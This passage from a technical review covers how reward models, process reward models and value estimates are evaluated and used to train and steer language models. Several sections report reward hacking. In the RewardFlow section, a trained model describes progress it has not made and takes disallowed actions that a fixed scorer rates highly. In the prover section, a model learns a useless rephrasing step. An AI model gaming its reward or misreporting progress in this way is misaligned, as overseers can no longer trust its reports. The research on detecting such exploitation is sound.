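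Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the advantage-based STARC distance. The advantage function is harder to obtain in large environments because it requires training a value function for the reference policy first. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order, so they were useful for ranking but not as absolute figures.

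### RewardBench 2

A reward model needs to be accurate on answers from the policy it will train, but developers often choose one by its accuracy on answers from other models. Those answers may not cover the kinds the policy produces, which is the same coverage problem found in off-policy evaluation.

The benchmark RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts with answers from 20 models or from people. In most categories, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of the prompts are questions written by people that earlier benchmarks hadn't used.

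Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in two uses. One was best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had one language model write 16 answers to each question in tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. Best-of-N selection depends only on how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, which is also what the benchmark mostly measures.

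The other use was training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The researchers trained the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. The benchmark helped identify poor reward models, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies.

A reward model's lineage mattered more than its score. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though that model shares a base model with Tulu 3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct gave little or no improvement. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also worsened results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. All 17 reward models used the same tokenizer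 as the policy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with unrelated model families.

### Errors that help and errors that harm

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) showed that some of these errors don't harm training and others speed it up.

Policy-gradient training tends to make an answer more likely if its score is above the policy's current average and less likely if it is below. A wrong score therefore matters little if it is still below average, or if the policy almost never gives that answer. An error can help when it lowers the score of a common but mediocre answer. In one simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. The best answer was rare at first, and with correct rewards the policy settled on the mediocre one for a long time. When the mediocre answer was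 wrongly scored at −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

A moderately high score for a bad but common answer can cause a similar delay, even if the best answer still scores highest. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt. Still, they point to a gap in STARC, which gives a distance of 0 to any two rewards that rank all policies the same way, even though one may take much longer to train on than the other.

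Shang and colleagues used this analysis to define harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the average score of the policy's own answers. Suppose that average is 5, the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 3. This ranking is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training would discourage both answers. If the rejected answer scored 7, the ranking would be an error under both measures.

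In one study, researchers trained four language models, each with 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model to judge the improvement. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help. But the correlations with the gains were all below 0.4, and some were negative, so none of these measures can replace a training run.

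### Checking the reward during training

A reward model that is accurate at the start of training may become less accurate as the policy's answers change. In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor measured this on mathematics problems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their reward model estimates the probability that an answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then froze it while they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

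The average gap between the predicted probability and the share of correct answers was 0.074 over 25,600 answers from the changing policy. The gap was 0.141 for a comparison model of the same size whose probabilities came from ordinary next-word predictions. The gap between the reward and the true results stayed stable during training, which suggests the policy wasn't learning to exploit errors in the reward.

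Agnihotri and Kapoor judged the trained policies only by reference answers. Training with the reward model raised accuracy on a standard test from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent, about the same as the 76.9 per cent from training on the reference answers. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, so most of the gain came from the reward model. But on problems that the original model usually failed, the reward model predicted 28 per cent correct when the true figure was 17. Both researchers work for the company that built the reward model, and mathematics has clear right answers, so independent tests on more open-ended tasks would be valuable.

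### A test protocol

1. Draw one set of prompts from those planned for training, and use it for every reward model. Keep some prompts aside for the final test.

2. Generate several answers to each prompt with the policy that will be trained. Score all of them with each reward model, and include answers from a fixed calibration policy if the test will run again later.

3. Compare scores only within a prompt. Subtract the prompt's average or the calibration policy's average, and never rank reward models by their raw scores. If their scales differ, compare the order of the answers or divide the differences by their typical size.

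4. Get labels from an independent judge, such as reference answers, software tests or people who can't see the scores. Another reward model is a weaker choice, since it may share the same errors. Calculate both ordinary and harm-aware accuracy.

5. Test the difference between reward models on the same prompts. Suppose two models choose the better of two answers on 350 and 370 of 500 prompts, and they disagree on 60. The difference is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 1.5. Treating the results as independent would give 2.8 and make the difference look like noise.

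6. Train the policy briefly with each of the leading reward models, keeping all other settings the same, and add a run with random rewards. Repeat the runs if the results are close.

7. At several points in training, generate new answers and repeat steps 3 and 4. If the reward keeps rising while the judge's ratings stall or fall, stop and collect new labels on the current policy's answers.

8. Choose the reward model whose trained policy does best on the unused prompts according to the independent judge.

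## Using value estimates with language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which we can treat as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token or the next line of reasoning. The only reward comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Q-value of a step is then the probability that a particular model will finish the answer correctly after that step.

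Process reward models score each step of an answer. Some learn from people who mark each step as right or wrong, so their scores describe the step itself. Many others learn from automatic labels that depend on how a model continues the answer after that step. Their scores are Q-values for that model, even if the developers call them measures of correctness.

### Scoring a partial answer by finishing it

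*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) describes the usual way to produce these labels. A model finishes the same partial answer several times, as in the earlier test of critics, and the label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. A network then learns to predict the labels from the text, so it can score new partial answers without finishing them. The labels are noisy. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, the standard error is 18 percentage points for a label from 8 completions and 11 for one from 20.

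Suppose the next step in a math problem could be either a clever substitution or the start of a long routine calculation. A strong model and a weak one both complete the solution from each step.

| Next step | Strong model succeeds | Weak model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 80% | 10% |
| Routine calculation | 70% | 40% |

All four figures are correct Q-values. If a developer trains a process reward model on the strong model's completions and uses it to guide the weak model, the reward model will score the substitution higher. The weak model will then succeed 10 per cent of the time instead of the 40 per cent it could have achieved.

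The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If the weak model can try four times after the substitution and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, its success rate rises from 10 to 34 per cent. Step labels should therefore come with the name of the model that finished the answers and its sampling settings.

### Rewarding progress under a second model

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) want to improve one policy, which they call the base policy (π), but deliberately score steps with a different one, the prover policy (μ).

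Their step score is the prover's advantage. Adding a step to a text always leads to the same next state and earns no immediate reward, so the advantage is simply the change in the prover's success rate:

A^μ(s, a) = success rate of μ after the step − success rate of μ before it

One reason to use the change in success rate instead of the rate itself comes from beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps only the best few at each step. Suppose a new step lowers the success rate of partial answer X from 60 to 55 per cent, while another raises that of partial answer Y from 30 to 50. Ranking by Q-value favours X, but Setlur and colleagues argue that the search should also give Y credit for its progress. If the model were just finishing one of the two answers, X would still be the better choice, because a partial answer's history doesn't affect its chance of success. Credit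 for progress can help when the search continues, because the search then keeps a wider variety of approaches.

A failed experiment gives another reason. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model with the prover's Q-values instead of its advantages, the model learned to begin every answer by saying it would rephrase the problem. A strong prover can still solve a restated problem, so this useless step had a high Q-value, even though its advantage would have been about zero.

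The full score combines both policies:

Score = Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

Q^π estimates how often the base model will succeed if it continues from the step. A^μ measures how much the step would help the prover, which never takes over from the base model. Their sum is therefore not the value of any single policy, and we shouldn't read it as a probability of success.

Giving each step only its own advantage changes what the model learns. With a very large α, the model would mostly choose the steps that best prepare the prover to finish. Adding the prover's advantages to the reward and summing them over the rest of the answer would instead be potential shaping, with the prover's success rate as the potential, so the best policy would stay the same.

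### What makes a good prover

Using the base model as its own prover makes the policy-gradient update larger but doesn't change its direction, because the update already uses the base model's advantages. A very weak prover fails after almost every step and a very strong one succeeds after almost every step, so both have advantages close to zero.

Between these extremes, a simple choice is to give the base model several attempts and a checker. Suppose the base model succeeds 10 per cent of the time after one step and 30 per cent after another, a gap of 20 points. With four attempts, the success rates become 34 and 76 per cent, and the gap grows to 42 points. With 32 attempts, they become 97 and almost 100 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

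A prover must also broadly agree with the base model about which steps are better. We can see why from the performance difference lemma. For a small update of the idealised kind that Setlur and colleagues analyse, the gain in each state is proportional to:

average of (A^π)² + α × average of (A^π × A^μ)

Both averages are over the base model's choices. Suppose a strong base model chooses equally often between two steps, and succeeds 92 per cent of the time from the first and 90 per cent from the second. A weak prover succeeds 50 per cent of the time from the first and 20 per cent from the second. With α = 1, the gain is proportional to 0.0001 + 0.0015 = 0.0016, sixteen times what it would be without the prover. A weaker model can therefore help improve a stronger one. If the prover's success rates were swapped, the sum would be 0.0001 − 0.0015 = −0.0014, and the base model would learn to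 prefer the worse step.

Setlur and colleagues state a different lower bound on the gain, in which variation in the prover's advantages counts as a benefit in itself. Their proof appears to drop a minus sign. In the reversed example, their bound would be positive even though the base model gets worse at that choice. That bound isn't needed for their practical advice, which is to find a prover that separates the base model's steps without contradicting the base model too much.

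### Results with provers, and a later test

In their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues used Gemma language models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems. For each base model, they collected more than 300,000 partial answers with estimated success rates and trained a verifier to predict those rates.

In beam search, the combined score was over 8 per cent more accurate than best-of-N selection with a reward model that scores only complete answers. The paper's abstract reports that it reduced computation by a factor of 1.5 to 5, while the results section reports a factor of 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest. A prover with 4 attempts worked better than one with 2 or 32. With the Gemma models themselves as provers, the 27-billion-parameter model benefited more from the 9-billion-parameter prover than from acting as its own prover.

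The combined score also worked as a reward in reinforcement learning, where it improved the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 11 per cent and the 9-billion-parameter model's by 15 per cent, at least 7 per cent more than training on final outcomes alone. It reached the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster. The smallest model was the best prover for both models.

The added benefit may come from exploration. Training only on outcomes discourages every step of a wrong answer equally, whereas the prover's advantages can reward a good step even when the final answer is wrong. Consistent with this, given 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained only on outcomes solved fewer problems than it did before reinforcement learning. The version trained with a prover solved more than the outcome-only version at every number of attempts up to 128.

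Lee and colleagues later tested the method with Qwen models. They used the method to label 80,000 solutions, trained a process reward model on those labels, and compared it with a model trained on ordinary completion labels. The prover labels raised the score on PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgement, from 38.8 to 49.6. When the process reward model was used to pick among complete answers to mathematics problems, the prover labels raised accuracy only from 45.4 to 47.2 per cent. Labelling took 17 per cent longer and generated 2.4 times as many tokens.

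Their own method scored 58.8 on PRMBench and cut labelling time by 84 per cent compared with ordinary completion labels. It measures how much a step raises the probability that the labelling model assigns to the correct answer, relative to several wrong ones. The score reflects what that model would answer if it had to stop reasoning after the step. It isn't a Q-value for any continuation, because no model finishes the solution.

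### When the policy changes and the scorer doesn't

Training changes the base model, but a fixed process reward model keeps predicting the success rates of the policies used to produce its labels. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, the base models overtook their provers within a few updates, yet the fixed process reward models continued to help. The experiments also scored the outcome of each answer, which limits how much a model can gain from errors in the step scores.

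In *RewardFlow*, Feng, Han and colleagues (2026) report much worse results with fixed scorers. They trained a small Qwen model on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, using step rewards from Web-Shepherd, a published scorer. The average step score rose from 0.193 in the first ten of 100 training steps to 0.911 in the last ten, while the share of successful purchases fell from 3.89 to 0.56 per cent. The model had learned to describe progress it hadn't made. The scorer received the model's past thoughts and actions but not the past web pages, so it could do little to check these claims.

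In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, they examined 100 actions from a model trained with another published scorer, AgentPRM. None of the actions was on the allowed list, often because the model combined several commands into one, yet their average score was 97.8. In the same situations, the policy released with AgentPRM chose only allowed actions, which scored 0.19 on average.

These failures show that a rising step score is no evidence of a rising success rate. It is unclear how much the scorers' age contributed, because both were scoring an unfamiliar model from the start, and the missing web pages and the lack of a check for allowed actions made exploitation easier. Repeating the earlier calibration check on the current model's own partial answers can reveal whether a scorer is out of date.

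Feng and colleagues calculate step rewards from the current model's attempts instead of using a fixed scorer. They merge matching situations from several attempts at a task into one graph and find the shortest observed route from each situation to success. A situation d steps from success has a value of 0.9ᵈ, and the reward for an action is the change in value. Moving from three steps away to two gives a reward of 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081, even if that attempt later fails.

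These values are calculated as if the agent will follow the shortest route, which may combine pieces of different attempts. They are therefore closer to Q* than to the current model's Q-values. On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 62.8 per cent of the time with this method, versus 50.0 per cent with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the final results of several attempts at the same task. The model succeeded 48.4 per cent of the time when GRPO also used the best of three other fixed scorers.

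### One value network for many models

Another way to keep up with a changing policy is to make the policy an input to the value network. An ordinary value network learns V^π(s) for one policy, while a policy-conditioned network learns V(π, s) for many. In 2020, before this idea was used with language models, Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber gave a value network the policy's parameters as input, and Harb and colleagues described each policy by its responses to a set of test states.

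*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model by its past results. The paper's network, also called V0, receives 256 earlier prompts, a record of whether the model succeeded on each, and one new prompt, and it predicts the probability that the model will succeed on the new one. A frozen text-embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a small trained adapter extracts the features relevant to difficulty. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, then treats the record as a table and predicts the missing result. When the policy changes, the user replaces the record without retraining V0.

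The tests used about 247 checkpoints of each of three models, saved during training on mathematics problems. For each problem, V0 predicted which of two checkpoints would succeed more often. On one model's checkpoints, it was right 94.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.5 per cent for an ordinary value model that continued training alongside the policy. On problems that neither V0 nor the ordinary value model had trained on, the figures were 89.5 and 46.7 per cent.

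V0 was worse at telling easy problems from hard ones for a given checkpoint. The score is the probability that V0 gives a higher prediction to a problem the checkpoint solves than to one it fails, so guessing would score 0.5. V0 scored 0.913 in the main test but only 0.710 on the unseen problems.

The difference matters because a value network can take what Zhang and colleagues call a shortcut. Suppose one model solves 90 per cent of problems and another solves 10 per cent. A network that always predicts success for the strong model and failure for the weak one is right 90 per cent of the time without using the new prompt. The same shortcut helps when comparing two checkpoints on one problem, so the 94.0 per cent figure partly reflects how well V0 identifies the stronger checkpoint.

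To discourage the shortcut, part of the training compares two problems under the same record, one the model solved and one it failed, so any amount that V0 adds for a strong record cancels out. Adding this comparison to the ordinary training objective raised the within-checkpoint score slightly, from 0.686 to 0.705, and raised accuracy across checkpoints from 78.3 to 83.9 per cent.

V0 can also route each prompt to one of several models. The record then combines success with cost, and the user sets the balance between them. Across 12 benchmarks, V0 achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than two earlier routers, EmbedLLM and Model-SAT. Routing satisfies the assumption behind the prediction because the chosen model writes the whole answer. V0 can't yet choose between partial answers because it makes predictions only for the initial prompt.

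### Steering text token by token

Value estimates can also guide a model while it writes, without retraining it. At each position, the method multiplies the model's probability for each candidate token z by a factor that grows with its Q-value:

New probability ∝ π(z | s) × e^(Q(s, z)/α)

Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their Q-values are 1 and 2. With α = 1, the new probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. A larger α keeps the text closer to the original model.

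Ideally, Q would be Q*, the value of a token if the best possible continuation follows. Nobody knows Q*, so an earlier method, controlled decoding, uses the Q-values of the original model. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a model already trained to produce high-reward answers. For each of ten candidate tokens, this aligned model generates a completion, and a reward model scores the result. If the aligned model was trained for a different reward, the method reweights its completions, as in importance sampling.

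Each score assumes that the aligned model will finish the answer by itself, but Transfer Q* adjusts the probabilities again at every later token. This does no harm if the values are accurate and the aligned model was trained for the intended reward. Shifting probability toward tokens with higher Q-values raises the average Q-value in every state, so the steered model does at least as well as the aligned one, apart from the effect of considering only ten candidates. The scores then underestimate the steered model's true values. In practice, however, a single completion per token gives a noisy estimate.

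Transfer Q* achieved up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding, although the comparison used an approximate version of controlled decoding because its code wasn't available. This measure favours Transfer Q* because the method steers toward the same reward. With GPT-4 as a separate judge, Transfer Q*'s answers matched or beat those from controlled decoding 65 to 67 per cent of the time. If every completion runs to the end, Transfer Q* needs about 200,000 extra tokens for a 200-token answer.

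*Collab*, by Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), extends this approach to several aligned models. At each position, every model proposes candidate tokens and estimates the final reward if that same model writes the rest of the answer. The method subtracts a penalty for models that differ strongly from a reference model, then picks the token with the highest score.

Each estimate again assumes that one model will generate the rest of the response, but Collab makes a new choice at the next token. Apart from the penalty, this is generalised policy improvement. The penalty weakens that method's guarantee because it can favour a token with a lower expected reward.

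Switching between two models sometimes produced answers that neither gave alone. Two models each answered −10 when asked for 10 + 10 + 10 − 30, while the combination answered 0. Across seven test settings, GPT-4 rated Collab's answers at least as good as the alternatives' 50 to 74 per cent of the time. Combining two similar models worked poorly, and adding more varied models raised the average reward.

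### Ranking candidates for the same state

Steering and GRPO both compare candidates that start from the same state, so a value estimate must rank those candidates correctly. A high correlation across many states doesn't show that the estimate can rank candidates from the same state.

In the air-conditioning study described earlier, Shioda and colleagues tested whether their learned controller's critic could score a language model's proposals without simulating the rest of the day for each one. Across 470 proposals, the critic's estimates and the simulated returns had a correlation of 0.9995. But the critic picked the best proposal in only 7 of 30 states. With about 16 proposals per state, random guessing would have picked the best one in about two of the 30.

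Most of the variation in returns came from differences between states, such as how much of the day was left. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 100 across all proposals but only 1 among proposals for the same state. A correlation of 0.9995 would still allow independent errors with a standard deviation of about 3, which is large enough to make the ranking of proposals within a state unreliable.

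Shioda and colleagues therefore rejected the critic and used the simulated returns as rewards. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, for 200 steps, but neither its proposals nor its control of the building improved. Accurate scores can reinforce good actions only if the model already proposes them. In separate tests before and after training, the model was poor at predicting how a change in the equipment settings would affect temperature and carbon dioxide.
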